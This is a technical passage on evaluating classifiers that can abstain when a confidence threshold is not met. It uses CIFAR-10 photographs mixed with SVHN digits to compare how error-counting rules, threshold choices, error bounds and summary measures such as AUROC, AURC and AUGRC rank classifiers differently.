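Judged by the true labels, D has a lower error rate and gives almost 7,000 more correct answers than E. The wrong rule makes E look more than four times as reliable as D because it counts D's 7,840 correct answers on blurred photographs as errors. A developer who optimised under this rule would train a classifier to reject images it could have labelled correctly.

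### Matching label numbers

An experimenter who knows the right rule can still apply it incorrectly in code. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both commonly use the numbers 0 to 9 as class labels, but 3 means "cat" in CIFAR-10 and the digit 3 in SVHN. A program that compares only the numbers will count "cat" as the correct answer for a picture of a 3.

If the predictions are unrelated to the digit in the picture, and the classifier uses its ten labels equally often, about 10% of them will match by chance. In the worked example with both full test sets, this affects the retained error as follows.

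| Threshold | Digits retained | Chance matches | Correct retained error | Error reported by the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,032 | 2,603 | 73.6% | 66.4% |
| 0.9 | 2,603 | 260 | 23.3% | 21.1% |

The ten digits are not equally common in house numbers, so the match rate can differ from 10% if the classifier favours some labels. Two classifiers that retain the same number of digits could get different error rates just because one favours "automobile" (label 1) and the other favours "truck" (label 9).

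With both full test sets, digits make up 72.2% of the images, so the error at a threshold of 0, the left end of the curve, must be at least 72.2%. A curve that starts at 66% must contain a mistake. The program can prevent this by replacing every SVHN label with a number that no CIFAR-10 class uses, such as −1, before comparing labels with predictions.

### Known classes in the unfamiliar set

The rule for digits also requires that the unfamiliar set contain no familiar classes. This is a safe assumption for SVHN, whose images are close crops of house numbers, but not for many other datasets.

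*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined Tiny ImageNet, which researchers often use as the unfamiliar set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. About 15% of Tiny ImageNet's test images show CIFAR-10 classes. These images include six breeds of dog, such as golden retrievers and chihuahuas, and three kinds of cat. If a CIFAR-10 classifier answers "dog" for a golden retriever, the answer counts as an error under the usual rule.

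Suppose the test set has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images, and 1,500 of the Tiny ImageNet images show CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier retains 9,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 mistakes, 1,200 Tiny ImageNet images of CIFAR-10 classes with 50 mistakes, and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images of new classes. If every Tiny ImageNet prediction counts as wrong, the retained error is 2,300/11,200, or 20.5%. With the correct labels it is 1,150/11,200, or 10.3%, because half of the 2,300 apparent errors are correct answers.

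Yang and colleagues relabeled the images of known classes as familiar and retested three published detectors. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector accepts when its threshold retains 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | Original split | Corrected split |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.5% | 55.0% |
| Energy score | 1.6% | 50.6% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% |

The detectors had seemed almost perfect, but they were rejecting everything from Tiny ImageNet, including its dogs. Yang and colleagues conclude that such detectors respond to small differences between data sources rather than to what the images show.

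A rough calculation shows why the change is so large. Moving 1,500 images into the familiar set brings it to 11,500, and a threshold that retains 95% of them can reject only 575. If a detector gives the 1,500 moved images the same low scores as the rest of Tiny ImageNet, it has to accept at least 925 of them, or 62%. It then also accepts about 62% of the truly unfamiliar images, within the range of the measured results.

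Current benchmarks remove much of this overlap. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images from its CIFAR-10 test because they overlap with CIFAR classes.

The problem is worse for ImageNet classifiers, because their thousand classes cover many everyday objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution inputs. They found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 20.2% from ImageNet-O and 4.9% from OpenImage-O. Some overlaps come from the datasets' own categories, such as hayfields, since "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases an image happens to include an ImageNet object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

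These overlaps can penalise the better classifier. One image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which the test counted as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and its rejection of the image counted as a success. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors were on images that contained an ImageNet class.

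The overlap may also explain a contradiction in the paper by Liang and colleagues. They state in their definition that a classifier always errs on "label-shifted" images, but in an appendix, using ImageNet-O as the example, they write that classifiers are not always wrong on them and that a system should not reject them blindly. If a fifth of the ImageNet-O images contain a known class, a classifier can label some of those correctly, but images that contain a known class do not fit the definition.

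Checking every image by hand is slow but effective. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this for NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and removed any image with even a partly visible ImageNet object.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

An ordinary error count gives the same weight to a cat labelled "dog" and a digit labelled "truck". Both mistakes may be trivial in a photo album. In a hospital, confusing two similar conditions might lead to nearly the same treatment, while a confident diagnosis from an unusable scan could be dangerous. In other applications, mislabelling a familiar input may do more harm than labelling an unfamiliar one.

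Xia and Bouganis give each kind of mistake its own cost. A retained familiar image with the wrong label costs β, and a retained novel-class image costs 1 − β, where β is between 0 and 1. With the symbols used earlier, the average cost of a retained prediction is

R_β(τ) = [(1 − β)·π·a_out + β·(1 − π)·a_in·e_in] / [π·a_out + (1 − π)·a_in].

At β = 0.5, this is half the ordinary retained error, so it ranks classifiers in the same order. The next table applies the formula to the worked example at a threshold of 0.9, where the classifier retains 11,603 predictions, of which 100 are for misclassified photographs and 2,603 are for digits.

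| β | Meaning | Average cost | Part due to digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A retained digit costs nine times as much | 0.203 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | Both cost the same | 0.116 | 96% |
| 0.9 | A misclassified photograph costs nine times as much | 0.030 | 74% |

Even when a misclassified photograph is assigned nine times the cost of a digit, digits account for three quarters of the total cost, because the mixture contains so many of them. The two kinds of mistake contribute equally only when the ratio is 26. Average costs can be used to compare classifiers within a row but not across rows, because changing β also changes the unit of cost.

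The cost parameters used by Narasimhan and colleagues and by Franc and colleagues serve the same purpose. The formula above penalizes a cat mislabelled "dog" and a cat mislabelled "truck" equally. Franc and colleagues' version lets the user set a separate loss for each pair of true and predicted labels, so these two errors can count differently. Liang and colleagues leave class-specific losses to future work and give medical diagnosis as a case that needs them.

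### Corrupted photographs mixed with corrupted digits

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, combine covariate shift with novel classes. Half of their test images have correct answers and half do not. They study test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives in use. One simple method, Tent, adjusts the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions. This can help with blurred photographs, but Tent also does it on digits, for which high entropy would be better.

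Li and Shelhamer used a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Each batch of 200 test images was half CIFAR-10 photographs and half SVHN digits, all with the same type of corruption at the highest of five levels. They tested 15 types and reset the network after each one. A photograph counted as correct if the network retained it with the right label, and a digit counted as correct if the network rejected it. Their "mixed accuracy" is the average of the percentage of photographs counted as correct and the percentage of digits counted as correct.

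They tried many thresholds on the test corruptions and kept the one with the highest mixed accuracy. This would normally make the results too optimistic, but they got the same thresholds using four corruptions that were not part of the test.

The table shows results with maximum probability as the confidence score. The first column of numbers gives the best accuracy on photographs at any threshold. Reaching that accuracy requires accepting nearly all inputs, including the digits. The other columns use the threshold with the highest mixed accuracy.

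| Method | Best accuracy on photographs | Photographs retained and correct | Digits rejected | Mixed accuracy | Retained error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 76.6% | 36.8% | 56.7% | 45.2% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 74.8% | 49.2% | 62.0% | 40.4% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.2% | 53.9% | 64.1% | 38.3% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 72.3% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.0% | 69.9% | 79.7% | 74.8% | 22.5% |
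| UniEnt | 84.7% | 70.8% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 18.3% |

SoTTA, OSTTA and SAR are designed to exclude unreliable images when adjusting the model. UniEnt lowers the entropy of predictions for images it classifies as familiar and raises it for the others. The sigmoid version of Tent replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class.

The last column follows from the published percentages. UniEnt retains 15.9% of the digits, and it both retains and correctly classifies 70.8% of the photographs. The two sets are the same size, so the retained error is at least 15.9/(15.9 + 70.8), or 18.3%. The real figure is higher because some misclassified photographs also pass the threshold.

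SoTTA has the highest accuracy on corrupted photographs but also the highest minimum error on the mixture, so ranking the methods by that accuracy alone would put the worst one for this mixture first. UniEnt has the lowest accuracy and the lowest minimum error. Accuracy on photographs varies by less than 2 percentage points across the methods, while the share of digits they reject varies by 47 points.

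Adaptation can also make digits harder to detect. Without adaptation, the network's accuracy on photographs was 81.7% and its AUROC was 0.779. Tent raised the accuracy to 85.3% but lowered the AUROC to 0.700. UniEnt improved both, to 84.6% and 0.872.

Mixed accuracy can be misleading, because a system that rejected every image would score 50%, with 0% on photographs and 100% on digits. That is higher than the 42.6% for Tent without a threshold, which labels 85.3% of the photographs correctly, and the 45.5% for SAR when it uses its own filter to reject images. Retained error avoids this problem because it is undefined when nothing is retained, but a system that answers very rarely can still score well on it.

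The study also shows a limit to calculating the error for any share of digits from a single measurement of a_in, e_in and a_out. The calculation requires a fixed classifier, but an adapting network changes with the images it receives, so an experimenter has to measure the three rates again at each share. Tent's best accuracy on corrupted photographs was 87.9% when it received only photographs, 87.2% when half the images came from CIFAR-100, and 85.3% when half were digits. In a similar test on ImageNet, the accuracy of OSTTA on familiar classes fell from 40.1% to 35.0% as the share of unfamiliar images rose from 25% to 75%, while a network without adaptation stayed at 18.2%.

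## Choosing a threshold and comparing classifiers fairly

A threshold of 0.9 can be strict for one classifier and lenient for another, even when both are tested on the same mixture and errors are counted the same way. The error-confidence curve depends both on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones and on the confidence values themselves. A curve of error against coverage depends only on the ranking.

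### The same ranking with different numbers

Suppose an engineer replaces every confidence in the worked example with its square, so that 0.95 becomes about 0.90. Squaring keeps positive numbers in the same order, so the ranking of all 36,032 images doesn't change. But a squared score reaches 0.9 only if the original confidence was at least √0.9, or about 0.949. Suppose 8,500 photographs, 50 of them misclassified, and 1,200 digits have original confidences that high.

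| Score | Threshold | Photographs retained | Of these, wrong | Digits retained | Coverage | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 9,000 | 100 | 2,603 | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Original | 0.949 | 8,500 | 50 | 1,200 | 26.9% | 12.9% |
| Squared | 0.9 | 8,500 | 50 | 1,200 | 26.9% | 12.9% |

The squared score is no better than the original at separating right answers from wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it has little more than half the error of the original, but raising the original score's threshold to 0.949 gives the same result. The two risk-coverage curves are identical because both scores retain the same predictions at any given coverage. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the confidences in order.

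A lower error-confidence curve can therefore come from better ranking, lower confidence scores or both. To compare ranking alone, an experimenter can set each classifier's threshold so that all of them retain the same fraction of the photographs, such as 90%, and then compare the fraction of digits retained and the error rate on the retained photographs. This also keeps the comparison independent of how many digits the test set contains.

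### Temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling is an exception. In the earlier example it reversed the order of two images at T = 1,000, but a much lower temperature can also do this. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that the scaling can be applied directly to the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T, then dividing by the sum so that they add up to one again. At T = 2 this means taking square roots before dividing. The next table applies the scaling to two images and three classes.

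| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Image 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

For image 1, the square roots are 0.775, 0.447 and 0.447, so the new confidence is 0.775/1.669, or 0.46. For image 2, it is 0.762/1.502, or 0.51. A system that retains only the more confident of the two predictions would choose image 1 before scaling and image 2 after it.

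The reason is easier to see if the confidence is written as 1/(1 + S), where S is found by dividing each other class's probability by the largest probability, raising each ratio to the power 1/T, and adding the results. With two classes, S has only one term, so changing T cannot change the order of the images by confidence. With three or more, a higher temperature increases small ratios proportionally more than large ones, so the order can change.

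*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which lowering the temperature also changes the order of images ranked by confidence. One image has a confidence of 0.40, with the remaining probability split equally among the other three classes. It ranks second of three images at T = 1, first at T = 0.3 and last at T = 3.

Temperature scaling probably changes the order of confidences more often than Rabanser and Papernot suggest. They consider such changes rare because two confidences cross only at isolated temperatures and only for finely tuned logits. In the example above, the confidences cross at about T = 1.15, and their order stays reversed at every higher temperature. In the tests by Berger and colleagues, a high temperature raised the AUROC of maximum probability on SVHN by 0.012, so at least 1.2% of the pairs of a photograph and a digit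 must have changed order. The effect may be smaller at the mild temperatures that engineers use for calibration, but recomputing the risk-coverage curve after temperature scaling is safer than assuming it is unchanged.

### A low error with few answers

A classifier can have a low error at a given threshold because it discards nearly every input. If only 20 very easy photographs get a confidence above 0.9, and all 20 are classified correctly, the error-confidence plot will show a retained error of zero at 0.9, even though the classifier would be useless at that threshold.

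Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose a cautious classifier, F, retains 4,000 photographs, 20 of them misclassified, and 400 digits at a threshold of 0.9. Its retained error is 420/4,400, or 9.5%, compared with 23.3% for the classifier in the worked example. Someone who compared the two only at 0.9 would choose F, but the other classifier is better. At a threshold of 0.99, it gives 7,485 correct answers and 275 wrong ones, while F at 0.9 gives 3,980 correct and 420 wrong.

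For this reason, Ovadia and colleagues also plotted the number of predictions above each confidence level for blurred CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and for newsgroup messages mixed with an equal number of unrelated sentences, but not for CIFAR-10 mixed with SVHN. In their MNIST experiments, a network with a probability distribution over its weights had the highest accuracy among high-confidence predictions, but it was also the least confident method overall and the least accurate on the ordinary test images. That accuracy at high confidence is useful where a confident mistake would be harmful, but an accuracy curve alone does not show how many inputs the method leaves for someone else to classify.

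Calibration can have a similar drawback. According to *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020), adjustments made after training, such as temperature scaling, push accurate predictions into the low-confidence range. A fixed threshold then discards more correct answers.

Krishnan and Tickoo penalise this loss by measuring the fraction of all predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. They judge certainty by entropy, but a confidence threshold works in the same way. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier in the worked example retains 8,900 correct predictions and discards 23,829 wrong ones, so it scores 32,729/36,032, or 90.8%. If F also labels 95% of all photographs correctly, it scores 83.5%, so this measure ranks the two classifiers in the opposite order to the retained error. Like mixed accuracy, however,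 the measure rewards a system that discards everything, which would score 73.6% here.

### How far to trust a point on the curve

The number of retained predictions also determines how precise the error rate is. If 200 predictions remain and 10 are wrong, the retained error is 5%. Its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.015,

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher range, from 2.4% to 9.0%.

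A rival classifier with 5 wrong answers among 200 has half the error rate, 2.5%. But if the two samples are independent, the difference of 2.5 points has a margin of about 3.7 points, so the classifiers may be equally good. Estimating an error rate of 5% to within 1 point takes about 1,800 retained predictions. The simple formula gives a margin of zero when there are no errors, but with 200 correct predictions out of 200, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

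Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their predictions, so one curve being below another at ten successive thresholds is much weaker evidence than ten independent tests. The same few images may account for the whole gap.

Classifiers or scores can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images. Gogulapati resampled the CIFAR-10 test images with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the AUROC of several error-detection scores each time. Entropy had an AUROC 0.0003 higher than maximum probability, with a 95% interval that included zero. A score that combined both with a feature distance had an AUROC 0.042 lower than maximum probability, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. All the scores came from one trained network, so the intervals reflect the choice of test images but not the variation between training runs.

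### When the threshold is the right axis

Sometimes a user has to set the threshold τ before seeing any test results, and does so by treating confidence as the probability p that a prediction is right. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as asking a person, the expected cost of retaining a prediction is 10(1 − p), compared with 1 for asking. Retaining is cheaper when p is above 0.9, so the user sets τ to 0.9.

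For this user, the scale of the confidence scores matters as much as their ranking. In the worked example, the original score has an error of 23.3% at a threshold of 0.9, so each retained prediction costs 2.33 on average, compared with 1.29 for the squared score. Both are worse than asking a person every time. An error-confidence curve shows the difference between the two scores, but a risk-coverage curve does not show it. The threshold is also the right axis when a program has a fixed cutoff and engineers occasionally replace the classifier behind it.

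The results of Ovadia and colleagues suggest that calibration on familiar images does not solve the problem of scale, so comparing ranking alone is not enough. After temperature scaling, their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence matched its accuracy well on mildly corrupted photographs, but the mismatch became much larger under stronger corruption. In a test on advertising data with randomly altered categories, temperature scaling made the predicted probabilities less accurate. A user who relies on a confidence of 0.9 therefore needs a test on unfamiliar inputs that plots results against confidence.

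Training can also cause differences in scale, for example through the numerical size of the targets in ensembles trained by regression. To cover both properties, a comparison needs the error-confidence curve, the risk-coverage curve and the number of predictions retained at each threshold.

### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that ignoring where the threshold falls hides poor separation. Even when AUROC is perfect, the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images can be very narrow. An experimenter who has seen both sets of scores can find the gap, but a user usually has to choose the threshold without knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive.

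They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), which uses an unfamiliarity score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the confidence. At each threshold, they calculate the fraction of familiar images wrongly flagged and the fraction of unfamiliar images missed. They plot both fractions against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. The AUTC is 0 if all familiar images score 0 and all unfamiliar ones score 1, and 0.5 if the score carries no information.

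AUTC has a simpler form. The area under the curve for familiar images is equal to their average score, m_in. The area for unfamiliar images is one minus their average score, m_out. Therefore

AUTC = (1 + m_in − m_out)/2.

AUTC depends only on the difference between the average unfamiliarity scores of the photographs and the digits. If a classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 0.6 and every digit 0.5, the unfamiliarity scores are 0.4 and 0.5. AUTC is then 0.45, close to the value for a useless score, even though AUROC is a perfect 1.

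Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine sets of scores to show how far AUROC and AUTC can diverge. Three sets with an AUROC of 1 had AUTCs of 0.05, 0.29 and 0.43. The set with the highest AUTC, also 0.43 after rounding, had an AUROC of 0.955, which most researchers would call excellent.

They also compared two real detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP uses an output layer designed to become less certain as an image gets farther from the training data. On SVHN, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.899 and an AUTC of 0.40, and SNGP had 0.991 and 0.18. The two areas behind each AUTC give the average unfamiliarity scores, which were 0.45 on photographs and 0.65 on digits for ODIN, and 0.03 and 0.66 for SNGP. The digits had nearly the same average under both methods, so almost all of SNGP's advantage in AUTC came from its lower scores for photographs.

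The main weakness of AUTC is that rescaling the confidences changes it, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, an engineer could replace every confidence above 0.55 with 1 and the rest with 0. AUTC would fall from 0.45 to 0 without improving the ranking. But choosing 0.55 requires knowing where the digits' scores lie, which the user does not know. AUTC is therefore more informative when nobody has adjusted the scores to suit the unfamiliar test set.

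AUTC also favours scores near 0 and 1 over scores that are accurate as probabilities, and it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the two areas separately, along with the error rates at a fixed threshold. They do not settle whether a wide gap between the scores makes a detector more reliable on new kinds of images, so the practical case for AUTC is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

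### Setting the threshold on held-out photographs

To reach a target coverage without needing labels, an engineer can set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training and sort them from highest to lowest confidence. For a coverage of 90%, τ is the confidence of the 900th photograph. The coverage on new photographs should be close to 90%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point from the choice of the 1,000 photographs.

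The method works well on familiar data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 selective classification methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, using a tenth of each dataset to set thresholds for seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. On the datasets with more than two classes, coverage never fell more than 2 percentage points below the target for four of the methods, including maximum probability.

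Choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate requires labelled images and more caution. An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that retains the most predictions with an error below 5% may have chosen one that met the target only by chance. Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* study, which also used CIFAR-10, addresses this problem in four steps.

1. Use one set of images to fix up to 21 candidate thresholds for each score.
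2. On separate calibration images, count how many predictions each threshold retains and how many of those are wrong.
3. From these two counts, compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target, choose the one that retains the most predictions.

The bounds have to hold for all candidates at once. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set give 315 candidates, so each bound may fail with a probability of only 0.05/315, or about 0.016%. This makes the bounds strict. With entropy as the score and 1,000 calibration images, the chosen threshold retained 846 predictions, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong, but the upper bound on the error was 4.03%. On the test set, the same threshold retained 84.8% of the photographs with an error of 2.05%, well under the 5% target.

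Smaller calibration sets reduced the coverage to 80.6% with 500 images and 70.8% with 250. The arithmetic of the bound explains much of the loss. If none of the m retained predictions is wrong, the upper bound U satisfies

(1 − U)^m = 0.05/315.

Setting U to 5% gives m = 171, so with 250 calibration images, a score must retain at least 171 predictions without error to meet the target. Entropy met this requirement, but distance from class averages did not meet the target with either 250 or 500 images. In those cases the system retained no predictions, so its error rate was undefined.

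Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method relies on the same kind of bound. When Pugnana and colleagues applied it to 16 of their methods, it worked well for moderate targets but was unreliable for strict ones. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error made by always guessing the most common class. The best methods averaged about a third of this target error. The worst, which trains a separate network to predict the classifier's errors, averaged nearly three times the target. The guaranteed error rate is therefore worth checking on new labelled images, even when the data are familiar.

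### Why the guarantee lapses when digits arrive

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, Gogulapati's bound holds only for images from the same population as the calibration images. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* tested only ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and Gogulapati makes no claim about changed or unfamiliar inputs. Calibrating on photographs measures a_in and e_in but not a_out, the fraction of digits that will pass the threshold.

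A small a_out is enough to break the promise. Gogulapati's entropy threshold retained 8,482 test photographs, 174 of them misclassified. If the full SVHN test set is added, the retained error stays at or below 5% only if

(174 + 26,032·a_out)/(8,482 + 26,032·a_out) ≤ 0.05,

which means that at most 1.0% of the digits may pass. With only 101 digits in the test set, the error would be 3.2% even if every digit passed.

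Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how many SVHN digits pass thresholds set without any SVHN images. One threshold retained 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. They set the other using CIFAR-100 as a separate unfamiliar set, so that the fraction of CIFAR-10 images rejected equalled the fraction of CIFAR-100 images retained. The last column gives the share of digits among all retained predictions when the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets are mixed.

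| Detector | Basis for the threshold | CIFAR-10 retained | SVHN retained | Digits among retained predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 only | 95.0% | 50.9% | 58% |
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 17.0% | 35% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 only | 95.0% | 5.0% | 12% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 83.8% | 0.8% | 2% |

In the rows based on CIFAR-10 alone, the two detectors retain the same fraction of photographs, but ODIN retains ten times as many digits. Using CIFAR-100 makes both thresholds stricter and removes most of the remaining digits, but it also lowers coverage on photographs by 11 to 15 percentage points. This precaution is useful but gives no guarantee for SVHN, since digits could have higher confidences than the objects in CIFAR-100.

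Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for all the unfamiliar test sets, because a user cannot choose a new one for each kind of unfamiliar image. They also warn that a common metric, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, has two meanings. If familiar images are the positive class, the threshold retains 95% of them, and the rate is the fraction of unfamiliar images that are also retained. If unfamiliar images are the positive class, the unfamiliar test set determines the threshold, which rejects 95% of those images, and the rate is the fraction of familiar images that are also rejected.

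Pugnana and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on unfamiliar images, though they did not run CIFAR-10 classifiers on SVHN. They kept the thresholds they had set on familiar data and gave the image classifiers pictures of random pixels, all of which a classifier should reject. None of the 16 methods rejected every picture on all 20 image datasets. The best was an ensemble of ten networks with entropy as the score, which accepted 22% of the pictures on average. Its acceptance rate fell from 46% at a target coverage of 99% on familiar images to 15% at a target of 70%.

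The same kind of ensemble accepted 35% of the random pictures when the score was the average of the members' own confidences, although that version had the lowest error on familiar data. It likely accepted them because this average ignores disagreement among the members about the label.

The results also depended heavily on the training data. At the five lowest target coverages, most methods trained on SVHN rejected almost all the random pictures, while most methods trained on microscope images of tissue accepted nearly all of them at every target. The thresholds were set by the same procedure in both cases, and it controlled coverage well on familiar images.

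In a milder test, Pugnana and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 classifiers images from CIFAR-100. At a target coverage of 70%, the two ensemble methods accepted about 6% of these images, and all the other methods accepted more than 8%. They also tested the reverse of the pairing considered here, giving CIFAR-10 photographs to classifiers trained on SVHN. At the same target, 11 of the 16 methods accepted fewer than 1% of the photographs. Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar sets can change the result, so CIFAR-10 classifiers may treat SVHN digits differently.

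An operator can extend the guarantee to digits by drawing the calibration images from the inputs the system receives and marking every digit as having no correct answer. The bound then covers both kinds of error, but only while the mixture stays the same. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.9 meets a 5% target when digits are 1% of the inputs but not when they are half, so the operator has to recalibrate whenever the mixture changes.

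## Single-number measures for mixed test sets

An error curve shows a classifier's error rate at every confidence threshold, but studies that compare many methods on several datasets usually rank them by a single number. For OOD detection, that number is usually AUROC. AUROC treats every CIFAR-10 image as one to accept, even if the classifier mislabels it, so it can rank methods differently than the error rate of retained predictions does.

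### How AUROC and retained error conflict

The table shows six invented inputs, of which four are photographs and two are digits. The classifier labels three of the photographs correctly. The softmax score is the usual confidence, and a higher distance score means the image is closer to the training data.

| Input | Softmax score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
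| Photograph 2, right | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Photograph 3, right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Photograph 4, wrong | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Digit 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Digit 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the four photographs with each of the two digits gives eight pairs. The softmax score ranks the photograph higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/8, or 0.625. Two of the three failures involve photograph 4, whose low score is useful because its predicted label is wrong. The distance score ranks every photograph above both digits, so its AUROC is 1.

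Suppose the softmax score of photograph 4 were 0.85 instead of 0.40. AUROC would rise from 0.625 to 0.875. But at a threshold of 0.6, the system would retain five predictions with two errors instead of four with one, so the error rate of retained predictions would rise from 25% to 40%.

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a task that avoids this conflict by grouping wrong answers on familiar images with OOD inputs. They trained networks on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 60 classes, SVHN and three more datasets as OOD inputs. Deep ensembles did best on the combined task. Some popular OOD detection methods made it harder to find the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.

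### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) uses whether each prediction is correct in place of the OOD label. It is the average of the retained error rates as predictions are added one at a time, from most to least confident.

| Predictions retained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 0.247 |
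| Distance score | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 0.331 |

The softmax score does better on AURC, where lower is better, but the distance score does better on AUROC. The two AURC values differ only because of the point at which two predictions are retained, where the distance score already includes photograph 4. A score that ranked all three correct predictions first would have an AURC of 0.192, the lowest possible for these predictions.

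*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected error rate of retained predictions when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. A coverage of 1% therefore counts as much as a coverage of 90%, even if nobody would run a system that rejects 99% of its inputs.

On a mixed test set, much of the AURC is unavoidable. If a fraction A of all predictions is right, even a perfect ranking leaves an area of

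1 − A + A·ln A,

which comes from averaging the lowest possible retained error over all coverages. In the worked example with both full test sets, A is 0.264 and this minimum is 0.385. A random ranking would score 0.736. An AURC of 0.40 would thus be close to perfect on this mixture but terrible on CIFAR-10 alone.

### Why a few confident errors dominate

An error at position t of the ranking adds 1/t to the retained error at step t, 1/(t + 1) at the next step, and so on down to 1/n at the last of n steps. The sum of these fractions is the error's weight, and its contribution to AURC is this weight divided by n. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that for very large samples the weight approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of predictions with equal or lower confidence. The average weight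 is 1, but the weight has no upper limit. It is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the most confident 1%.

With 36,032 predictions, an error in first place has a weight of about 11, or 16 times that of an error in the middle. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this emphasis is excessive and comes from averaging a quantity that was never meant for averaging. Retained error is the right figure for someone who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Traub and colleagues prefer a different figure for comparing methods across thresholds, which they call generalized risk:

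generalized risk = wrong predictions retained / all predictions, retained or not.

Generalized risk equals coverage times retained error. In the worked example, at a threshold of 0.9, the retained error is 23.3% and the generalized risk is 2,703/36,032, or 7.5%. As the threshold rises, generalized risk can only fall or stay level.

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. Traub and colleagues derived a second formula for it:

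AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f)·A·(1 − A) + ½(1 − A)².

AUROC_f is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and A is again the fraction of correct predictions. The first term is the area added by ranking mistakes, and the second is the area that remains with a perfect ranking. For the six inputs, A is 0.5. AUROC_f is 8/9 for the softmax score and 7/9 for the distance score, which gives AUGRC values of 0.153 and 0.181, respectively. AUGRC ranks the two scores in the same order as AURC.

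The next table shows how much one error adds to each measure when there are six predictions.

| Position of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.408 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Moving an error up one place always adds the same amount to AUGRC, here 1/36, but it adds five times as much to AURC at the top of the list as at the bottom.

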